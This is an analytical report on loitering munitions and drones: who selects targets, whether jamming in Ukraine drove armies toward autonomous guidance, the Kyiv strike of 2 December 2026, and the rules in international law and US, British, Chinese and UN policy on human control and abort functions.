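| Mission log | When someone approved a target, when the link failed and when the attack began | What the operator saw or knew |
| Recorded video | What was in view, and when a mark appeared on the target | Whether a person or software placed the mark |
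| Software settings | The permitted area, the target profile and whether an attack required approval | Whether the weapon used everything it was allowed to do |
| Recovered hardware | The sensors and software on board | Which mode was active during the attack |

Suppose a log shows that an operator marked a truck at 10:02:05, the link failed at 10:02:11 and the munition hit the truck at 10:02:20. A person chose the target, but nobody could abort during the last nine seconds. If instead the link failed at 10:02:01 and the log contains no approval, software may have chosen the truck, but the crew could also have entered its coordinates before launch. The settings would show which of these happened. The video could then show whether the truck was the one the crew intended to hit.

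Radio intercepts would help with timing, but they can't replace these records, because a lack of radio traffic between the munition and its operator is consistent with both a weapon that selected its own target and one that continued to a target a person had already marked.

The other side is most likely to obtain evidence from hardware. Armenian forces captured SkyStrikers in 2020, and examining them could show whether they carried software that recognizes targets. In Libya, a photograph posted in April 2020 showed part of a Warmate, according to its maker, WB Group. Bode and Watts note that this didn't reveal who had operated the weapon. A photograph also can't reveal the weapon's settings, though an intact onboard computer might.

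The army that launched the weapon normally holds the rest of the evidence. Its control station can record what the operator saw and did, but it receives nothing more from the munition once the link fails. The munition's computer may record what happens afterwards, but the explosion usually destroys it. An attack without a link is therefore the hardest kind to reconstruct, unless the munition fails to explode and somebody recovers its memory intact.

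## Whether jamming in Ukraine has led to autonomous guidance

Ukraine is a better test than Nagorno-Karabakh of the claim that jamming pushes loitering munitions toward autonomy, because both armies there have jammed drones heavily for years. The claim is a chain of four steps:

1. Jamming breaks the links between drones and their operators.
2. Broken links make more drones miss.
3. Onboard guidance restores the hit rate.
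4. Armies therefore adopt onboard guidance and give up the operator's control over the end of the attack.

A further step would be to move from software that follows a marked target to software that finds one. The claim that jamming has led to autonomous guidance holds only if every step in the argument is true, and automation that armies would have wanted anyway is not evidence for it. Most of the evidence concerns FPV drones, which outnumber loitering munitions in Ukraine, but the guidance works in much the same way in both.

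### Jamming and broken links

The jamming of drones in Ukraine is well documented. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment by blocking signals within about 200 to 300 m, and larger jammers to disrupt much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

American drones sent to Ukraine were poorly prepared for jamming. Skydio, a Californian maker of reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that its older X2 used fixed frequencies because the US military had written its requirements in the early 2010s with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. In Ukraine the X2 lost its connection, flew shorter distances and gained a poor reputation. The Switchblade 300 dates from the same period and reportedly had trouble with Russian jamming too. But there seem to be no public figures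 on how many Switchblades lost their links or how many of those missed, so we can't learn much about the second step from its record.

Manufacturers first responded to jamming by improving their radios. Skydio built a new model that resists jamming, and AeroVironment turned to frequency hopping and quicker radio changes for the Switchblade. In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, sent Ukraine its V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which at first relied on frequency hopping and stronger links rather than full autonomy. CSIS reports that it passed a test against seven powerful jammers. Later it flew about 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. The V-BAT carried software for navigating without GPS on that flight, but it must also have kept a working link to send the coordinates.

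### How much of the missing is due to jamming

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only about 10 to 15% of the time. Highly skilled operators typically reach 30 to 50%.

CSIS gives jamming as one of four causes of the move to autonomous guidance. Hills and buildings also cut the link when a drone descends. Moving targets are hard to hit, especially from the side or head-on. The drones are also hard to fly, because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, sometimes with a signal delay of two to three seconds. A truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 m in that time, so even without jamming a pilot can miss it by several truck lengths.

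Skilled operators hit two to five times as often as ordinary ones against the same jammers, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. Some of the gap may come from better equipment or easier missions, and skilled pilots may be better at avoiding jamming. But if jamming alone explained the low hit rate, practice wouldn't help nearly so much.

The second step is therefore incomplete. Broken links do make drones miss, but a mediocre pilot would often miss even with a perfect link.

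### The rise from 10–20% to 70–80%

The best-known figure for the third step is that onboard guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It comes from the March 2025 CSIS paper, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The lower range roughly matches operators' accounts. CSIS's summary of findings gives no unit, test or number of flights for the higher range. No named source has publicly reported measuring a 70–80% hit rate, and the manufacturers interviewed had a commercial interest in the technology.

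Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses a different baseline and gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, claims a hit rate of at least 75% in real conflicts for munitions that use the company's software.

We can convert these rates into munitions per hit. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, one hit takes 1/*p* munitions on average.

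| Case | Hit rate | Munitions per hit | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV missions | 10–15% | 6.7 to 10 | Ukrainian operators, in interviews |
| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 | Ukrainian operators, in interviews |
| FPV drones with onboard guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 | No named measurer |
| Munitions with Shield AI's software | At least 75% | 1.3 or fewer | The maker's president |

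At a 15% hit rate, a hit takes about 6.7 drones on average, and at 75% it takes about 1.3. This is close to CSIS's statement that crews can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The difference is larger for a crew that wants a 90% chance of at least one hit. It would need 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher.

The number of drones that guidance saves depends on the hit rate without it. Raising the hit rate from 15% to a skilled pilot's 40% cuts the number of drones needed per hit from 6.7 to 2.5, and raising it to 75% with guidance saves only about one more. So most of the saving could come from better pilots, if an army could train enough of them.

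The definition of a hit also matters. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point. A drone that reaches a tank but misses its weak spot may count as a success yet leave the tank able to fight.

Where the count starts could make an even bigger difference. A maker might count only drones whose pilot locked on to a target, while an infantry unit would probably count every drone it launched. If half of the drones crash, get lost or lose their link before anyone can lock on, a 75% hit rate after lock-on is only 37.5% per launch, or 2.7 drones per hit. A Ukrainian developer told reporters in May 2025 that crews did struggle to bring quadcopters with this guidance within range of a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The developer called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't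 recognize targets at 500 m. Two months earlier, CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km.

The two accounts may describe different cameras and software, but their disagreement is a good reason to treat 70–80% as what guidance can achieve in favourable conditions. Guidance very probably raises hit rates, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much, or how much of the gain comes from defeating jamming rather than from replacing an unskilled pilot.

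### Ukrainian guidance modules

A typical Ukrainian module is a small computer, often with its own camera, that manufacturers add to an existing drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one for about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying, using one algorithm to follow the truck and another to steer the drone.

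The VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS was among the most widely used systems, works similarly. The pilot flies to the area, identifies the target and locks on. The software then steers the drone to the selected point, even if the target is moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example toward thinner armour. The VGI-9 can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, so that the pilot can take over again afterwards. The chain leaves out this use of automation to restore human control.

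In both systems a person chooses the object, but the army gives up the ability to change that decision late in the attack. Suppose a tank's jammer reaches 250 m and a drone approaches at 25 m/s. If the pilot locks on at 1 km, the link may still work for about 30 seconds, but nobody can intervene in the 10 seconds after that. An unguided drone would lose its link at the same point and probably miss, while a guided drone can continue its attack without the link.

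CSIS reports that software from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, detects targets by itself, locks on from 1 km and can distinguish infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. The category for civilian cars could help the software avoid them or let a user select them as targets, and the list alone doesn't show which. ZIR is also working on drones that could search a given zone and attack without any communications link.

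### Lancet's target lock

Russia used target-tracking software before Ukraine did. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia first used it on the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with it the next month. The most direct evidence that jamming led to autonomous guidance is the institute's statement that Ukraine pursued this technology partly because drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets.

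The Lancet's target lock did not work reliably at first. Footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Other videos showed successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers, but none that the institute examined showed a Lancet going after a camouflaged target. Western experts questioned how much of the process was automatic.

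The video of the miss shows that a working link wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a pilot has almost no time to respond to a swerve just before impact. One video can't establish an error rate, especially since Russia mostly publishes its successes. ZALA Aero may well have fixed the fault in later versions, but there seem to be no public figures on how often those versions lose their targets.

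### Fibre-optic drones and relays

Both armies also countered jamming with fibre-optic drones, which kept the operator in control. These drones unreel a thin glass cable as they fly. Video and commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and a hill between the pilot and the drone has little effect on the connection. As long as the cable doesn't snag or break, the pilot can watch and steer until impact and keeps every point of control that a radio link would give.

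The Institute for the Study of War describes the response to jamming as a turn away from onboard guidance. Both sides had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025, and instead expanded their use of fibre-optic drones, which are easier for a person to control than the drones they replaced. Russia was fielding them by mid-2024, and a Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that his side was concentrating on them too. They were simple, easy to make in large numbers and accurate against armoured vehicles.

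A cable can't reach Kyiv from Russia, so Russia has used satellites and relays over longer distances. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russian forces began fitting long-range drones with mesh radios after SpaceX blocked unauthorized Russian use of its Starlink terminals in early February 2026. Each drone in a mesh network can pass on signals for the others. Signals travel from ground stations near the front or the border through one drone to the next, and live video returns the same way.

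On 29 September Russia released footage of a strike on a Kyiv business centre in which a drone sent back video despite jammers throughout the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, said the attacking drone was a jet-powered Geran-5, which Russia developed from the Shahed. A second drone circled almost 3 km above it, relaying the signal and filming the strike. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk Russia was now flying these weapons "essentially like FPV" drones.

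As late as autumn 2026, Russia was adding human operators to a weapon whose basic version has none. This did not protect civilians, since the operators were choosing targets in a city, and human control does not by itself make targeting lawful.

Ukraine's Lyutyi, a long-range drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, is another exception. CSIS reports that it flies autonomously across a belt of jammers about 60 km wide. But its final approach is mainly manual, even against targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how the control link keeps working.

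### How common each answer is

The firmest figure on adoption dates from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced functions, about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate by Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year. The military had published no target, and the estimate doesn't show how many such drones were delivered.

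Breaking Defense described this as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems too high, because if half of a fixed number of drones became three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A year later, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand, while neural networks recognized objects and steered the last part of the approach. The headline, Norwegian for "Jamming forces AI drones to emerge in Ukraine", supports the fourth step, but only for the last part of the approach. According to a caption in the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. In September 2026 УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) likewise reported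 that AI helped drones navigate and recognize targets under jamming but couldn't yet fully replace the operator.

There seem to be no reliable public figures for 2026 on the share of drones that use fibre, relays or onboard guidance. Even good figures would need careful reading because the categories overlap. For example, a drone can use a relay to reach the target area and an onboard tracker for the last 300 m.

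The fourth step is therefore partly right. Both armies adopted target tracking partly because of jamming, and tracking removes the operator's control late in the flight if the link fails. But jamming was also a reason to adopt fibre-optic links, which protect that control, and nobody has shown which change was larger.

### From following a target to finding one

Software that finds a target can replace the operator's approval as well as remove the chance to withdraw it. Several reports suggest this has happened in Ukraine, but they differ greatly in quality.

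The oldest case dates from about 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* relays a claim by drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, made to *New Scientist*, that ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to their operators and no video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later sent other drones to check and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

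If this is true, people approved an area and the software selected and attacked targets within it. The claim is specific, and an engineer has little to gain by admitting to something that Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits, except perhaps a reputation for advanced technology. But the claim rests on one person's word. Nobody watched the attack, so even the people who launched the drones had to infer from the aftermath which targets the drones had selected.

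A more recent example is the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using it. Its software helps pick out a particular target, lock on and complete the attack, and the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean from launch, in which case the drone finds the target itself, or only from lock-on, in which case it follows a target that has already been found.

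The Institute for the Study of War described a winged Russian drone that flew in groups in May 2025, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognize one another. This is apparently the model Ukrainians call the V2U. It reportedly navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, then detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. At that rate it would use roughly 11,000 to 18,000 a year, which is a lot for an experiment but less than 1% of the drones Ukraine alone contracted for in 2024.

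Beskrestnov has since described the V2U and a new version of the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, as autonomous. He said that Russian software can recognize a soldier by his weapon and that Ukraine doesn't yet use such technology on a mass scale. RT, a Russian state outlet with an interest in publishing his remarks, reported them in *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026). They are still more believable than a Russian boast because a Ukrainian official is admitting that Ukraine is behind, although he might also want more money for Ukrainian programmes. Looking for a weapon is better than looking for a human shape, but the software still couldn't determine from that whether the soldier was trying to surrender.

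A Molniya drone was involved in the Zaporizhzhia deaths of 6 July 2026. According to LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage found that the drone chose its target by itself. Dubow (2026), in the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, adds that it had no connection to its original operator and may have been the first Russian drone to attack entirely on its own software's decision. If the drone carried no radio, nobody could have approved a target during the flight, but its crew could still have set the petrol station as its target beforehand, using coordinates or a picture. Dubow also writes that the drone delivered its payload, whereas an earlier Ukrainian account blames the deaths on wreckage from a crash into a wall.

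Together, these reports make it likely that both sides have used drones that select targets without an operator. The V2U is the strongest case, because Russia has launched it repeatedly and Ukrainian specialists have examined it. In none of these cases does a public record show which target the software selected and when.

### The strike on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

The best recent evidence of a link between jamming and autonomous guidance comes from Kyiv. On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked the city and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. The attack damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

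Beskrestnov blamed the pattern of damage on jamming. He said Ukraine had put two electronic "domes" over Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. This left the drones with only their own guidance, he said, so they were striking essentially "anywhere". He said a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that the drones used a different algorithm on 2 December.

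His account fits the events of the year well. Russia lost Starlink in February, had relays working by late summer, and then faced stronger jamming of them. If autonomous attack was the next response, the whole sequence took place within ten months, over one city.

But Beskrestnov seems to have inferred the cause from the damage. He pointed to "the events of the day", not to recovered software or recordings. At least four explanations fit a scattered pattern:

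| Explanation | Who or what chose the point of impact |
|---|---|
| The drones recognized buildings or vehicles and selected some | Software |
| They flew to stored coordinates and missed because of poor navigation | A person, with a large error |
| They lost guidance and dived on whatever was below | Nobody |
| Air defences damaged them and they fell | Nobody |

Only the first is target recognition. The third would remove the person from the decision without replacing them with any real choice, and it may be closest to what Beskrestnov meant. In a vlasti.net summary of a Financial Times report (2026), he contrasts the normal search for a target with an algorithm under which the drone strikes anywhere.

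The study most often linked to the attack does not settle whether jamming has led to autonomous guidance. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN and the open-source investigators at the Molfar Intelligence Institute, examines Russian work on autonomous long-range weapons. It reports that Russia fits a module called Susanin to the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya. Susanin compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground so that the drone can navigate without satellites. Hardware of similar power can also keep a drone on course to an object an operator has chosen, and more powerful but still affordable computers can detect and classify targets.

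AIN and Molfar argue that only one step remains before a weapon needs no human involvement, and that the technology for it already exists. They also cite Ukrainian intelligence reports that such drones and cruise missiles have appeared. This evidence shows that the attack Beskrestnov describes was possible, but not that the 29 drones carried it out, because the study was prepared before 2 December and the module it reports in the Geran-5 is for navigation. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, nevertheless states as fact that Russia struck Kyiv that day with drones that use autonomous guidance. The claim is probably right if "guidance" includes navigation, but unproven if it means choosing targets.

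Wreckage from other Gerans is ambiguous for the same reason. Ukrainian investigators have found a camera in one drone and a magnetometer in another, according to Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*. The magnetometer measures the Earth's magnetic field to help the drone navigate. A camera could serve an operator, a navigation system, a tracker or recognition software, so we learn little from finding one unless someone can also read the computer it was connected to.

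Kryzhanivska reports another theory from the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones used against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its optical guidance and studying the results in footage that residents posted online. The timing suggests that the drones depended on cameras, but a remote pilot could have been using those cameras instead of guidance software. Russia may also have chosen daylight simply to frighten people when the streets were full.

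Other Ukrainian officials have described the recent strikes on the capital as aimed at specific targets. According to the vlasti.net summary, the head of the president's office, Kyrylo Budanov, accused Russia of openly targeting foreign embassies. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said that strikes on central Kyiv showed a greater willingness to take risks, since Russia had rarely attacked the government quarter by day before September. These accounts could be true even though they seem to contradict Beskrestnov's explanation, which could also be true, because people may have chosen the district and left the choice of building to software or chance.

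Sending 29 armed drones into a crowded city, knowing that jamming will probably cut their links, would still be a human decision with foreseeable results. Whoever sends them has accepted that they will hit something there.

### Reasons other than jamming

Armies would want onboard guidance even without jamming. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take people out of direct combat, because Russia has far more people. Guidance also helps Ukraine make better use of the people it has. Learning to fly an FPV drone well takes many hours, but a soldier can learn to use a guided one in 30 minutes to a day.

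The cost per hit would also lead an army to buy a guidance module for a small improvement in aim, whether jamming or poor flying had caused the misses. If a drone costs *c*, a module costs *m*, and the hit rate is *p*, the average cost of a hit is (*c* + *m*)/*p*. Suppose the drone costs $500 and the module $100. A hit costs about $3,300 at a 15% hit rate without guidance, and $800 at a 75% hit rate with it. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate only from 15% to 18%.

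AIN and Molfar make a harsher version of this argument. They suggest that users can do without human control when weapons are this cheap and numerous, and that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter. At that rate, about seven of the 29 drones over Kyiv would have struck the wrong target. An attacker who counts only successful hits could accept that, despite the harm to whoever was there.

Range is a separate motive for autonomous guidance, though jamming strengthens it. AIN and Molfar point out that without satellites or a chain of relays, a long-range weapon can attack only fixed objects whose coordinates its users already know. Software that recognizes targets would let it find and attack moving ones far beyond any radio link. The Fourth Law expects guidance for winged drones to extend their reach by 48 to 96 km, because the last part of the flight can take place below the radio horizon,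 where hills and the curve of the Earth would block the link even without jamming.

The dates also suggest that jamming is not the only cause. Skydio's tracking software began in 2014 as a way for consumer drones to film athletes. By 2023, three years before Russia lost Starlink, a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros was telling Russia's defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones. Jamming probably affected how quickly armies put such software into weapons, and may have determined when Russia relied on the software over Kyiv.

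Fibre-optic drones could help show whether armies are adopting autonomous guidance because of jamming or for other reasons. Nobody can jam these drones, so if armies start adding target tracking to them anyway, they must have another reason, most likely a shortage of good pilots.

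## What law and policy require, and who is responsible

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main rules on approving and stopping an attack come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, Ukraine and Armenia. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India and Azerbaijan have not, so the protocol doesn't bind several of the leading makers and users of loitering munitions. Much of what it requires in attacks also applies to them as customary law, which is based on what states generally do and accept as binding. States disagree about how much of the protocol applies in this way.

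### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target isn't a military one, has special protection (as hospitals do), or can't be hit without excessive harm to civilians, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

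States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An infantry operator under fire with two minutes of battery left doesn't have to check as much as a headquarters with a day to plan.

The duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether a detected object is a launcher or a civilian vehicle such as an ice-cream van. If this is right, writing a target profile isn't enough, because the detected object must also be verified. A Harpy's users can establish that air-defence radars of a certain type are lawful targets, but nobody checks the individual radar it attacks.

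An army that chooses the Harpy makes it impossible to check the target once the weapon is out of contact. If the army argues that the law requires only feasible checks and that none was feasible by then, it should also have to show that a weapon with a camera and a data link wouldn't have done the job. Sometimes it could show this, for example if the target radar was far beyond the range of any link.

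Article 57 doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies the duty mainly to the people carrying out the attack, which makes sense for loitering munitions because the operator usually has the best information. Switzerland once declared that this part of Article 57 bound only commanders at battalion level and above, but later withdrew the declaration. If armies still read the article that way, the duty would hardly apply to a platoon with its own Switchblades.

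### Whether the law requires an abort function

Article 57 requires an operator who has an abort command to use it if they can see that the attack has become unlawful. It doesn't require every weapon to have an abort command, since artillery is lawful without one.

The duty to choose careful methods applies to the choice of weapon. Suppose a mortar and a Switchblade are both available and suitable for attacking a truck in a village. If civilians might walk up to the truck, the ability to abort is a strong legal reason to use the Switchblade. The duty also applies to the settings of a single munition. A commander may choose a mode that gives up the ability to abort only if the expected harm to civilians without it isn't excessive and no safer option is feasible.

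Suppose an army attacks 100 trucks along a road. Jamming breaks the link in 40% of attacks, civilians come close to the truck in 5%, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that operators always abort in time when the link works. If the munitions end their mission when they lose the link, they hit 57 trucks and no civilians. If they continue to the marked truck, they hit 97. The 40 extra hits include two with civilians beside the truck, which an operator with a working link would have stopped.

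Article 57 doesn't say how many such strikes would be excessive. Two might be acceptable if the trucks carry missiles for an attack on a city, but unacceptable if they carry tents. In either case, the commander has to count those two strikes when choosing the mode, even though the weapon has an abort function. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same trucks, its operator could probably prevent both strikes, so a commander who had one available would need a good reason not to use it.

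Losing the link can also keep the duty to cancel from arising, because that duty begins when a problem becomes apparent, and without video nobody may notice one. An army could therefore avoid breaching the duty by making sure that nobody was watching. The other duties in Article 57 close most of this loophole because they apply before launch, when people choose the weapon, the area and the response to a lost link.

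### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't bind the United States, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. Each state carries out its own reviews, and few publish the results.

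A review of a loitering munition should cover every mode, including its behavior after it loses its link. A reviewer who tests only the advertised operator-guided attack may approve a weapon that behaves differently when jammed.

Software also makes it harder to say when a weapon is new. AeroVironment is adding target recognition to the Switchblade family, and an update could change whether a person or the software selects the target without changing the airframe or warhead. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons, recommends reviewing any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This is a sensible threshold that a new radio wouldn't normally meet but a new recognition model should, even if the company calls it a routine update.

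A weapon may also depend on equipment that isn't part of it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a network in which a sensor detects a possible target, software assesses it and a separate weapon attacks. If this network counts as a weapon system, states may have to review sensors and software that aren't weapons themselves. A reconnaissance drone that sends target data to a loitering munition could raise this problem.

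### US Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, on 25 January 2023. An update ordered in June 2026 could change the definitions in the 2023 text.

The directive distinguishes weapons by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if someone can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still use software to find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and steer itself to the one selected. Because the directive defines an operator as a person, only a human can make the assessments it reserves to operators (Sari, 2026).

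Under the directive, a munition that follows an operator-selected truck to impact is therefore semi-autonomous, much like a "fire and forget" missile, with or without a data link to the operator. The Bolt-M fits this description if it works as Anduril says. The original Harpy would be autonomous, because its users select a type of radar rather than a particular radar.

The 2012 version required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, after losing its communications link, select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a munition could end its mission, return to loitering or continue to a target already selected, but it couldn't search for a new one. The 2023 text adds a broader rule that also covers autonomous weapons. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander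 and operator intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must stop.

Neither rule completely bans weapons from searching for targets without a communications link. The Pentagon can approve an autonomous weapon for that purpose, but senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

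The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and the task. This flexibility is reasonable because a missile defence system on a ship and a munition over a town need different forms of supervision. But the phrase doesn't specify how long someone must look at a target, how senior that person must be, or whether anyone must be able to abort, so two officers could apply it to the same Switchblade attack and reach opposite conclusions.

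A bill in the US Congress would define semi-autonomous weapons almost as the Pentagon's directive does. The Pentagon can change its directive itself, but only Congress could change the bill's definition once it became law.

### British and Chinese policy

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. This sounds stricter than the American wording, but the policy allows people to exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand instead of supervising it in real time, so a Harpy confined to a small area for 20 minutes might satisfy it.

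In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One feature of such a weapon is that nobody can stop it after launch, which is closer to a rule on abort functions than anything in the American directive. But the paper lists four other features, including the ability to learn and expand its own capabilities in ways that people didn't expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover any loitering munition known to be in service, including the original Harpy, which may be impossible to recall but does not learn.

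### The UN draft on human judgment and control

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of a possible agreement.

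The group's draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It listed these measures, which states "should" take:

- Keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make the effects predictable and controllable, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
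- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission limits without human intervention.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" give it a way to destroy or disable itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures would improve on the phrase "appropriate levels" alone, because an inspector could check compliance with most of them, for example whether a commander has set a time limit. But "and/or" greatly weakens the measure on deactivation. A munition that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself when its fuel ran out, which wouldn't protect a civilian who walks up to the target before then. The draft also doesn't require a person to approve each target.

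The text became weaker in some respects before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By August, the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

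The adopted report still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people should exercise them, as In den Bosch explained at a later preparatory meeting (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report isn't a treaty, and Türkiye, where the Kargu-2's maker is based, agreed to it on the understanding that references to control create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

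### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, ended a day late without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

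The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group only formulated possible elements. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". But a state that opposes binding rules can take part until the end of 2028 and then refuse to make the text binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, those states couldn't overcome opposition from the United States and Russia.

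States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then agree on stricter rules, but probably without the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Loitering munitions under the UN definition

The report adopted in September describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

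Just before adoption, In den Bosch put his understanding of the text on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. He also said that people planning an attack have chosen a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular formation of vehicles, but that a system still counts as autonomous if they set only a class, such as tanks, and the system determines which ones to attack.

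| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-guided Harop | The operator, on video | No, unless it can also select targets by itself |
| Harpy | The weapon, from a class of radars | Yes |
| Munition that continues to a marked object after losing its link | The operator, before the link failed | Probably not, if it can only follow that object |
| Munition that searches for a new object after losing its link | The weapon | Yes |

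Whether the Harop falls within the definition depends on its software. If it has an unadvertised mode for choosing targets, it qualifies even if a crew never uses that mode. The Harpy stays within the definition even when its users send it to a small area around one known radar, because its capability hasn't changed. The Harpy is designed to attack equipment, but its warhead can kill the radar's crew.

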